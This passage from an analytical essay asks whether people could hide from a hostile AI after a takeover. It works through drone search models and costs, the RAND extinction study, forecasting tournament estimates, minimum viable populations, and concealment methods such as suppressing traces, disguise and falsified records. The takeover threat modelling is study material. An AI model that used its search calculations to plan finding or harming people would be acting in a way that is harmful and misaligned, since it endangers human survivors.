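The last column applies to a search that has to find everybody. If the fleet had a 95 per cent chance of finding any given group, it would still miss about ten groups out of 200. It would have to search for nearly three times as long to have a 95 per cent chance of finding them all.

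The bottom row shows how far present equipment is from the hypothetical fleet, and it overstates what that equipment can do. It assumes that the Linz drone detects everyone in its 30-metre strip, although the drone missed some of the volunteers in Austria and would probably do worse in a rainforest. It also assumes ten hours of searching a day, far more than the drone's batteries allow.

A 200-metre sweep width is plausible for a garden or a large fire in the open, but nobody has published a figure close to that for people under a closed canopy. The second row is therefore a better guide than the first for nomads, and even it may be optimistic.

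### Four assumptions behind the estimate

Koopman's formula assumes that each pass over a group is an independent chance to find it. But under a closed canopy, a drone may fail on every pass for the same reason. Suppose one group in ten lives where the drones' sensors cannot detect it, such as in a cave or under unbroken leaves. The search can then find at most 90 per cent of the groups, whether the AI sends 10,000 drones or a million. To find the rest, the AI would need a different kind of sensor or have to wait for people to come out.

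The formula also assumes that people do not react to the search. A group that hears a drone coming can put out its fire and lie still under the thickest cover, so the sweep width shrinks when the drone is overhead. The AI could use quieter aircraft or leave microphones and cameras on paths and riverbanks. The outcome is hard to guess because nobody has tested such drones against people trying to evade them in a rainforest.

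False alarms would lengthen the search. To reach 95 per cent, the drones have to inspect 16.5 million square kilometres of ground, counting repeated visits. If they raise one false alarm per 100 square kilometres and take ten minutes to check each one, the checks add less than 2 per cent to the search time. With one false alarm per square kilometre, the checks take 2.75 million hours, which is longer than the search itself. The higher rate is quite possible for a drone that looks for body heat, because monkeys, tapirs and wild pigs are all warm.

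Limited battery life and fuel would also slow the search. At 50 kilometres an hour, a drone with a 20-minute battery can fly 8 kilometres from its base and back, with almost no time left to search. The AI would need more than 25,000 charging stations to reach the whole forest with these drones. A petrol drone that flies for six hours can travel 300 kilometres. If each base served the land within 100 kilometres, the AI would need at least 175 bases. An average trip there and back would use 133 of the 300 kilometres, so the search would take about 1.8 times as long as it would without that travel.

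The AI would also have to transport petrol to the bases. Friction of terrain limited the kings Scott describes in the same way, since their oxen ate the grain they hauled. For an AI with its own factories, though, fuel and false alarms are mainly a matter of resources, and it could deal with them by building more bases and drones. Canopy and evasion are more serious obstacles because they can reduce the chance of detection to nearly zero, and then extra drones of the same kind hardly help.

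### Would it help survivors to be scattered?

The fourth step moves from finding most groups to finding all of them. A team at RAND, an American research institute that has long studied nuclear war, published a study of AI and human extinction in 2025. The team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025).

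The team examined whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change, but not whether it would try. The team thought some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer estimates that a few thousand would be needed to revive the species. The disease would have to kill about 99.99994 per cent of people to leave only 5,000 survivors.

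The team did not confirm its hypothesis. It concluded that causing human extinction would be very hard for an AI but not impossible. A combination of diseases could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone infected. The main obstacle would then be communities that cut themselves off. The AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way, and would presumably have to find any whose location it did not know. The team also thought that certain industrial greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable without the AI having to find anyone.

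Koopman's formula suggests that being numerous would protect those communities less than the RAND hypothesis implies. If the 800,000 survivors lived in groups of 30 spread over all the world's land, there would be about 27,000 groups. In about 15 days, a million drones with a sweep width of 200 metres, flying ten hours a day at the same speed as before, would reduce the expected number of unfound groups to one. Doubling the number of groups would add only one day to the search, because each day's flying finds the same proportion of the remaining groups.

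Concealment helps the survivors much more. If they can reduce the sweep width to 10 metres, the same search takes ten months and still misses any group the sensors cannot detect at all. Distance also helps, but only in proportion to the area the AI has to search, and the amount of land limits that area.

A million drones is a large assumption, and Vermeer lists four things an AI would need before it could use them to cause extinction. It would need the goal of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that pose the threat, the ability to win people's help and conceal its plans, and the capacity to keep operating without people to support it. The RAND team concluded that an AI lacking any of these would fail. A drone fleet needs electricity, spare parts and mines, so the last requirement matters especially in a long search. In *AI 2027*, the AI meets all four by building an economy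 of robots before it attacks. The two works therefore differ more on how likely an AI is to meet these conditions than on what would happen if it did.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on threats to human survival, criticised RAND for concentrating on how an AI could kill everyone directly. The Observatory argued that an AI could take control first, and that conquerors rarely need to kill most of the people they conquer. The Netherlands, which had about 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German aircraft bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people. Once in control, the AI could take as long as it liked, even billions of years, to find and kill the survivors.

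Even a slow search could find every group if it had unlimited time. In Koopman's formula, *P* approaches 1 as *t* grows, for any sweep width greater than zero. The 330 days in the table would not matter to a searcher with no deadline. But the AI would have to stay in control, and each group would have to remain at some risk of detection.

The Dutch example is less encouraging for the searcher than the Observatory suggests. Historians estimate that about 28,000 Jews went into hiding in the Netherlands during the occupation and that some 16,000 of them survived. The occupiers had detailed population registers, informers and a strong motive, but even after the country surrendered, they did not find everyone in the five years they had. They might have found many more people with more time.

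### A reason to keep looking

Many forecasters have doubted that an AI would look for remote people. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, estimated the risk of global disasters. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause this by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3 per cent.

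One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps 10,000 belong to uncontacted peoples. The uncontacted peoples alone would be twice the threshold for survival. Another team argued that people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea would pose so little threat to an AI that it would gain nothing by hunting them down. Others replied that an AI might invent weapons nobody had thought of.

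Scott Alexander, a blogger who later helped write *AI 2027*, argues by contrast in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that bombs and diseases might never reach every island, but an AI could search for survivors. He suggests this may be why the tournament's participants considered AI the most likely cause of extinction, even though they rated the risk as low.

The tournament's percentages factor in the chance that nobody builds a capable AI or that it never becomes hostile, so they do not show how likely a hidden group would be to escape a determined one. When asked to assume that human-level AI would exist by 2070, superforecasters raised their median estimate only to 1 per cent, and that figure still depends on the AI's motive as well as its ability. The forecasts also closed in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Alexander notes that by 2023 the reported cost of training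 GPT-4 had exceeded the superforecasters' median prediction for the most expensive training run by 2024.

The forecasters' point about motive is still good, and Koopman's formula strengthens it. A modest reason would be enough to look for most of the groups, but only a searcher with a strong reason would pay to find the last one. If drone flight costs $10 an hour, each halving of the number of unfound groups in the table's easy Amazon search takes about 380,000 flight hours, or $3.8 million, however many remain. The first halving finds 100 of the 200 groups at $38,000 each. The eighth would find, on average, less than one group, at nearly $5 million per group. With a 10-metre sweep width, all these search costs are 20 times higher, and the last group costs close to $100 million.

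Cheaper drones lower every figure in that calculation, but an AI with no interest in isolated people would not search for them even if the search were free. It might look for them if it expected survivors to rebuild and threaten it, or if it found people an obstacle to its expansion, as in the race ending. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an answer on the educational website AISafety.info, accepts that a hostile AI might ignore remote groups as long as they did not start to rebuild civilisation, but argues that they would probably die anyway as a side effect of the AI's industry.

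An AI could also find people while looking for something else. FireSat is meant to detect wildfires, and a mining company's drones would survey for gold, but either could record a camp. If an AI used the same images to manage forests or plan roads, locating the people in them might take almost no extra work. It would then need no separate motive to search for people, though it would still need one to act on what it found.

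People with ordinary motives could use cheaper searches long before any AI had its own reasons to look for isolated groups. Ranchers, loggers and missionaries already want to know where these groups live. If finding a village cost a few thousand dollars, a missionary group could pay for its own search.

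## What would staying hidden require, and what would it protect against?

A group that wants to escape a cheap search has to leave fewer traces, most simply by having fewer people. Thirty people light fewer fires and clear less forest than three hundred. But inbreeding, a run of infertile couples or a single epidemic can wipe out a very small population within a few generations, even if nobody ever finds it. It's not obvious that any population size is both large enough to last for centuries and small enough to stay hidden.

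### How small can a population be?

A minimum viable population is the smallest population that will probably survive for a given time. Published estimates for humans run from 80 to 44,000. Several come from research on generation ships, imaginary spacecraft whose crews would reproduce over generations on the way to another star. Such a crew is a fair model for people in hiding because nobody could join it from outside.

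The anthropologist John Moore thought 80 to 150 founders would be enough to avoid inbreeding over several centuries, according to *World ships* (2020), a review of research on multigenerational space voyages. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, reached a similar number by simulating a 6,300-year voyage on a ship with room for 500 people. Each year their program worked out who died, paired men and women at random, rejected pairs who were related, and decided by chance whether the others had a child. In year 2500 a disaster killed 30 per cent of the crew. About half of the simulated crews died out when they started with 50 people, but all 100 survived when they started with 98. This result doesn't rule out a small risk of extinction with 98 people, because if the true risk were 1 per cent, all 100 crews would still survive more than a third of the time.

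The low figure also depends on strict rules. Women could have children only between the ages of 32 and 40, and births stopped whenever the ship was 90 per cent full. People who had fled a state's registers would have to keep a stricter register of everyone's ancestors and decide which couples could have children.

A low birth rate was more dangerous in these simulations than inbreeding. When women averaged two children each regardless of crew size, even a crew of 14,000 died out after about 1,300 years, because two children per woman do not make up for people who die young or are infertile. In a simulation that allowed relatives to have children together, only about a tenth of the crew were inbred, on average as much as the children of first cousins. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (Turchin and Green, 2017) gives the rate of birth defects in such children as 1.3 to 1.6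 times the usual 3 per cent. A small population could probably survive this level of inbreeding.

Another anthropologist, Cameron Smith, recommended a crew of 14,000 to 44,000 people in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014). He wanted the crew to stay healthy despite at least one severe catastrophe in five generations. In Euronews (2018), he objected that a purely genetic minimum ignores real-world problems.

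Smith also set a high standard for genetic diversity. Centauri Dreams' *Optimal Worldship Populations* (2014) reports his finding that a crew of 150 would lose 80 per cent of its diversity in thirty generations. The usual formula gives a loss of only 10 per cent. It assumes that *N* people in each generation contribute equally to the next, so that the share of diversity left after *t* generations is (1 − 1/(2*N*))ᵗ. To lose 80 per cent in thirty generations, *N* would have to be about ten. Smith may have been counting rare gene variants, which disappear faster, or assuming that few of the crew have children.

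Other high figures apply to longer periods. American Scientist's *A Magic Number?* reports an estimate that any species, from insects to mammals, needs 5,000 adults to survive for one to ten million years. Even a thousand years would be a long time for a hidden group to last.

The first settlers of empty land are also a poor guide. Turchin and Green cite genetic evidence that only about 70 people founded the populations of Polynesia and the Americas, while *Early human settlement of Sahul was not an accident* gives at least 1,300 for Sahul, the former continent that joined Australia to New Guinea. These founders' descendants could spread out and multiply, but a hidden group that grew like that would leave more traces with each generation.

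Small groups of foragers seem to have needed neighbours. In *Life on the edge*, Blinkhorn, Timbrell and colleagues (2026) examined how people lived on Malta for at least a thousand years before farming arrived. By their most generous estimate, the island could feed about 170 foragers, but long-term survival probably takes a network of several hundred people, perhaps more than 1,000. They conclude that people must have kept crossing at least 80 kilometres of open sea from Sicily. Small isolated groups may also lose skills. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia, its people apparently stopped fishing and making bone tools.

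Five hundred people is a reasonable number for a worked example. It is about five times Marin and Beluffi's minimum of 98, and Live Science reports that Marin's group, in a later study, considered 500 founders safer than 98. If a third of the people contribute equally to each new generation, the formula predicts that the population will lose about 9 per cent of its genetic diversity in thirty generations. Five hundred is still far below Smith's figure, and one bad epidemic could leave too few people for the population to recover.

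### What 500 people would leave behind

Foragers need the most land. Blinkhorn and colleagues used data on recent foragers and wild plant growth to estimate how many people Sicily and Malta could once have supported. Their most generous model gives 0.11 to 0.47 people per square kilometre, so 500 people would need about 1,100 to 4,700 square kilometres. *Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul* gives a slightly higher density of 0.55 to 0.57, which would reduce the area to about 900 square kilometres. Ice Age Europe was much emptier. *Population dynamics and socio-spatial organization of the Aurignacian* estimates 0.059 to 0.254 people per 100 square kilometres, so 500 people would have occupied at least 200,000 square kilometres.

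They could not camp together for long, because they would soon eat all the food within a day's walk. Split into bands of thirty, they would have about 17 camps, with some 85 shelters and as many cooking fires in total. At the Mediterranean densities, the camps would be roughly 8 to 17 kilometres apart.

Splitting into 17 bands makes each camp harder to notice but gives a searcher 17 chances of finding one. If each band has a 2 per cent chance of being discovered each year, a single band has a 60 per cent chance of staying hidden for 25 years, but the chance that all 17 stay hidden is about 1 in 5,000. For an even chance that all of them stay hidden that long, each band's yearly risk would have to fall to about 1 in 600.

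The population could survive if a searcher found one camp and left the others alone. But a band of thirty has few possible partners for its young people, so the bands have to meet, and the paths between them could lead a searcher from one camp to the next. Marin and Beluffi's breeding rules would require even more contact, because somebody would have to match couples across all 17 camps.

Satellites can miss a nomadic population of this size, as they do the Mashco Piro, but neighbours may still know about it.

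Shifting cultivators need much less land than foragers but change it more. At the densities Scott gives, 500 cultivators could live on 17 to 25 square kilometres. Walker and colleagues' records of small gardening groups in the Amazon suggest that about 50 people clear 1 to 1.3 hectares a year, so 500 would clear 10 to 13. Brazil's largest known isolated gardening group, which has at least 500 people, clears about 20 hectares a year and is easy to spot from orbit.

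The 500 people could divide their gardens into patches of a quarter of a hectare, but they would have to cut at least 40 new patches every year while the old ones were still growing over. They could leave the cut plants to rot instead of burning them, as some bean farmers in Central America do. That would avoid the smoke and heat, but the clearings would still be visible. The crops would also lose the ash that fertilises poor soil.

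An underground settlement could avoid clearing any land. Marin, Beluffi and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Numerical constraints on the size of generation ships from total energy expenditure* that a crew of 500 eating only sweet potatoes would need 23 to 32 hectares of ordinary fields. Aeroponics, in which machines spray hanging roots with water and nutrients, would cut this to between 1.2 and 1.5 hectares. The aeroponic estimate is probably optimistic, because part of the gain comes from an experiment that counted small seed potatoes instead of measuring calories.

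Nobody could stay healthy on sweet potatoes alone. A diet with meat and dairy products would take 45 hectares even with aeroponics, because the animals need room to live. Marin and colleagues suggest insects as a substitute, and cite a calculation that each person would need about 1,000 mealworms a day.

Growing food for 500 people under lamps would take about 3 megawatts of electricity. This assumes that each person eats about 2,450 kilocalories a day, like Marin and colleagues' crew, which comes to an average of 59 kilowatts for the whole group. It also assumes that 2 per cent of the lamps' electricity ends up as food energy, which is plausible for crops under efficient lights. The plants would also supply oxygen and absorb the carbon dioxide that people breathe out, as long as the power stayed on. Fans to bring in fresh air would need only about 10 kilowatts, but the shafts would release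 warm, damp air at the surface.

Nearly all of the 3 megawatts turns into heat. A generator that turns a third of its fuel's energy into electricity adds another 6 megawatts of heat, making 9 in total. *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) warns that an underground settlement will overheat unless it can get rid of its heat, and suggests sending it to the surface or into rock, groundwater or ice. Nine megawatts would warm about 430 litres of groundwater per second by 5 °C, or melt about 2,300 tonnes of ice a day.

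If the heat escaped through one hectare of ground, it would be about as intense as midday sunshine, day and night. Using pipes to spread it evenly over a square kilometre would probably warm the surface by less than 1 °C, which would be much harder to detect. Digging deeper would not remove the problem, because rock gets about 25 °C hotter with every kilometre of depth, according to Turchin and Green.

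The residents could avoid most of the lighting by storing food. *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* also proposes making food chemically, without crops, but storing rice would be simpler. At 600 grams a day each, 500 people would eat about 110 tonnes a year, so a 25-year supply would fill about 110 large lorries. The vitamins would decay, and somebody would eventually have to deliver more rice. The builders would also know where the settlement was. Even 1.2 hectares of growing rooms, 3 metres high, would leave 36,000 cubic metres of rock to get rid of.

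### Submarines, islands and polar bases

Researchers who study human extinction have looked for places where some people might survive a global disaster. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) calls a place designed for this a refuge. "Shelter" is a clearer word, because such a place can be under a state's control. Beckstead argues that building one makes sense only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover when other survivors could not. He adds that government bunkers, submarines and isolated peoples already serve part of this purpose.

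Submarines are the best hidden of these. Water cools the reactor, which can power equipment that makes oxygen and fresh water. Turchin and Green recommend the US Navy's Ohio class, which carries 155 people, so our 500 would need four. If food and other supplies replaced each submarine's 24 missiles, each crew would have 1,416 tonnes, enough for five years at 5 kilograms per person per day.

No submarine is known to have stayed underwater for much longer than three months. Corrosion and marine growth damage the hull, parts break, and some systems for removing carbon dioxide use up chemicals. Turchin and Green think a submarine could last about five years at most without a dockyard. That is far too short for a population that has to last for generations, and most of the crew are men.

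An enemy may not know where a submarine is, but the navy that owns it knows its home port, its crew and roughly when it should return. Turchin and Green guess that 35 to 70 nuclear submarines are at sea at any time. They suggest painting a civilian shelter submarine yellow and having it broadcast a signal so nobody mistakes it for a warship. The crew could switch the signal off, but the design shows that surviving a catastrophe and staying hidden are separate aims.

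Remote islands could support people for much longer. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, prefer an island with fertile land, fresh water, high ground, a harbour and between 100 and 1,000 residents. One of their favourites is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean with about 3,000 sheep and a research station of about 45 people. It has no airport, and the ship from Réunion takes 28 days for the round trip.

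Kerguelen is remote but not secret. During the Second World War, German ships used uninhabited islands in the Arctic and the Southern Ocean as secret bases, and the Allies sent cruisers to Kerguelen to look for Germans hiding there. Turchin and Green picked 15 promising islands out of about a million. Anyone searching for survivors could use the same criteria and start with islands that have good harbours and fresh water, because those attract people who want to hide.

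Polar bases depend even more on outsiders. A station on the Antarctic ice grows almost no food and gets its fuel by ship, aircraft or tractor. The Antarctic Treaty also requires governments to tell one another about every station their citizens occupy, and allows inspections. Turchin and Green consider the Mars simulation station on Devon Island in the Canadian Arctic, but it houses about six people for part of the year and cannot feed them.

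The US Army's Camp Century, built inside the Greenland ice sheet in 1959 and 1960, came closer to a hidden settlement. It housed up to 200 people and had a small nuclear reactor for a few years. The ice kept squeezing the tunnels, and the army abandoned the camp in 1967. In April 2024, NASA scientists testing an airborne radar accidentally recorded its buried remains.

### Fewer traces, a false appearance or false data

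Suppressing traces works against the widest range of searchers, because it does not depend on what they are looking for, but it is also the least comfortable approach. People have to cook over small, well-covered fires, do without lamps, move often and give up gardens. Hoang Cam's stove shows that ingenuity can reduce some of this hardship, but traces can't fall to zero, since 500 bodies alone give off about 60 kilowatts of heat. Suppressing traces also limits group size, because each extra person adds to the traces in one place, and it rules out radio. People would have to carry messages between camps on foot, and a sick person might be days away from anyone who could help.

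People can also hide by looking like something a searcher will ignore. The US government built a bunker for Congress under a luxury hotel in West Virginia, where staff posed as television repairmen. It stayed secret for about thirty years, until a journalist exposed it in the early 1990s. The US Army described Camp Century as a research station, which was true, but the army was also secretly studying whether it could hide nuclear missiles in the ice.

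Disguise requires giving up less comfort. People living in disguise can have heating, lights and phones, and may need them, since the lack of a phone helped make bin Laden's house look suspicious. The size of the group has to suit the disguise. Five hundred strangers could go unnoticed in a large city, but not in one farmhouse. People in disguise can communicate only as ordinary residents would, and they will meet neighbours, landlords and doctors.

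A disguise prevents identification but not detection, so it offers little protection against someone who can afford to check every possible match. If a camp resembles 10,000 natural gaps in the forest, a rancher might not pay for a sharp image of each one, but a government could.

A group could also stay hidden if someone falsified the searcher's data. Burmese officials hid 1,000 houses in Rangoon by not counting them. Someone with access to a modern system might delete a record, mislabel the examples that train its software, or set up decoys. This would make life only slightly less comfortable for the people in hiding. But it requires skilled helpers who have access to the data and know that there is something to hide, and the group has to stay in touch with them to learn whether the false record has survived.

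Copies and independent sensors make it harder to hide a camp by falsifying records. If five separate records could each reveal a camp, and each attempt to falsify one has a 90 per cent chance of success, all five attempts will succeed only 59 per cent of the time. A clumsy change could also draw attention to the camp. Decoys are useful mainly against a searcher who has little time. If 17 real camps stand among 83 false ones, a searcher who visits them all in random order has more work to do but will still reach every real camp. Someone also has to build and maintain the decoys.

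A group could combine these methods, but their requirements conflict. People living quietly in a forest have to cut the communications they would need to maintain a false record. Living in a city makes small signs of life harmless but leaves names, faces and payments that somebody could check.

### Can a group know that nobody is watching?

People may hear a drone or find a camera on a tree, but they cannot tell when a satellite is taking their picture. If nobody comes, they may not have been seen, or an analyst may have seen them and had no reason to act, or may still be watching.

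A year without visitors is more reassuring to a hidden group if anyone who had located it would probably have visited by then. Suppose the group thinks there is an even chance that somebody has located it. If people who locate such a group visit within a year nine times out of ten, a year without visitors lowers that chance from 50 to about 9 per cent. If they usually watch from a distance and visit only one time in ten, it lowers the chance only to about 47 per cent.

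Some searchers watch quietly. The CIA observed bin Laden's house for about eight months before the raid, and Funai's teams keep their distance from the people they monitor. A group in hiding can't easily tell whether an observer wants to kill it or protect it.

The group also cannot safely test its own concealment. It could ask an outsider to search, but the outsider would have to know roughly where to look and could tell somebody else. Buying satellite images of its own camp would leave a record of the order. Even if no current software can find the camp, today's images will still be in the archives when better software arrives. The group therefore cannot work out which precautions are necessary, and may go without warm food for years to avoid detection by a sensor that nobody is using.

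### Which dangers can hiding prevent?

Hiding can protect people from raiders, who have to find their targets, but not from drought. Isolation, meaning little or no contact with outsiders, can also help people whose location is well known.

| Danger | Must somebody locate the people? | Does isolation help? | Does concealment help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raids, enslavement or forced contact | Yes | Yes, if distance or terrain slows attackers | Yes |
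| Hungry or armed survivors after a collapse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disease that passes between people | No | Yes | Only by keeping visitors away |
| Disease that birds or insects carry | No | A little | No |
| A changed climate, or dust that blocks sunlight | No | Very little | No |
| Loss of land to farms, mines or other industry | No | For a time | No, and it can make matters worse |

The influenza pandemic of 1918 shows that isolation can protect a population without concealment. Turchin and Green report that strict quarantine prevented any deaths in American Samoa. Neighbouring Western Samoa let in a ship with infected passengers and lost about a fifth of its people. Both island groups were well known, but they differed in whom they allowed ashore.

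Long isolation also leaves people without immunity to common diseases, and many isolated peoples in the Amazon fell ill after contact. Isolation therefore protects them only while it is nearly complete. Beckstead thinks it would be very hard for a pandemic to reach more than 100 isolated peoples at once, though he allows that an attacker could design a disease that animals carry or spray one from aircraft. Spraying a whole forest would not require knowing where anybody lived.

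A volcanic eruption, asteroid or nuclear war could put enough dust into the atmosphere to ruin harvests everywhere. Stored food would matter more than concealment, but Beckstead describes one case in which secrecy might decide who survives. If there were enough food for some people but not everyone, fighting or pressure to share could leave too little for anybody, while the residents of a secret, well-stocked shelter could keep theirs. Feeding 500 people in such a shelter would take 110 tonnes of rice a year.

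Even then, secrecy may not be necessary. Beckstead notes that a small armed group could seize and defend a grain store, or a remote community could protect its own supplies. Hungry neighbours would be much easier to hide from than a government with satellites, because most would be searching on foot and could not search for long.

The same distinction between short and long searches applies to hostile machines. Beckstead puts runaway AI among the disasters that no shelter could survive, and Turchin and Green say the same of a malicious superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Neither paper covers how the AI would find people. In their paper on islands, Turchin and Green are less certain, and suggest that killing small, harmless groups in remote places might not be worthwhile for an AI, at least at first. If the AI never looked for these groups, concealment would not protect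 them any more than being harmless already did. The AI could still destroy their climate or take their land.

Turchin and Green also imagine a computer virus that makes military drones and other robots attack people. The attack would end when the machines ran out of power, fuel or spare parts. Hiding would help far more in that case, because people on an island would have to stay unnoticed for weeks or months rather than generations.

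Concealment also keeps out people who might help. A doctor cannot vaccinate a family that nobody knows about, and a government cannot warn that family of a flood or evacuate it from a fire. Hidden people can also lose their land. In the Amazon, for example, a court is unlikely to protect a forest for a group whose existence nobody can prove.
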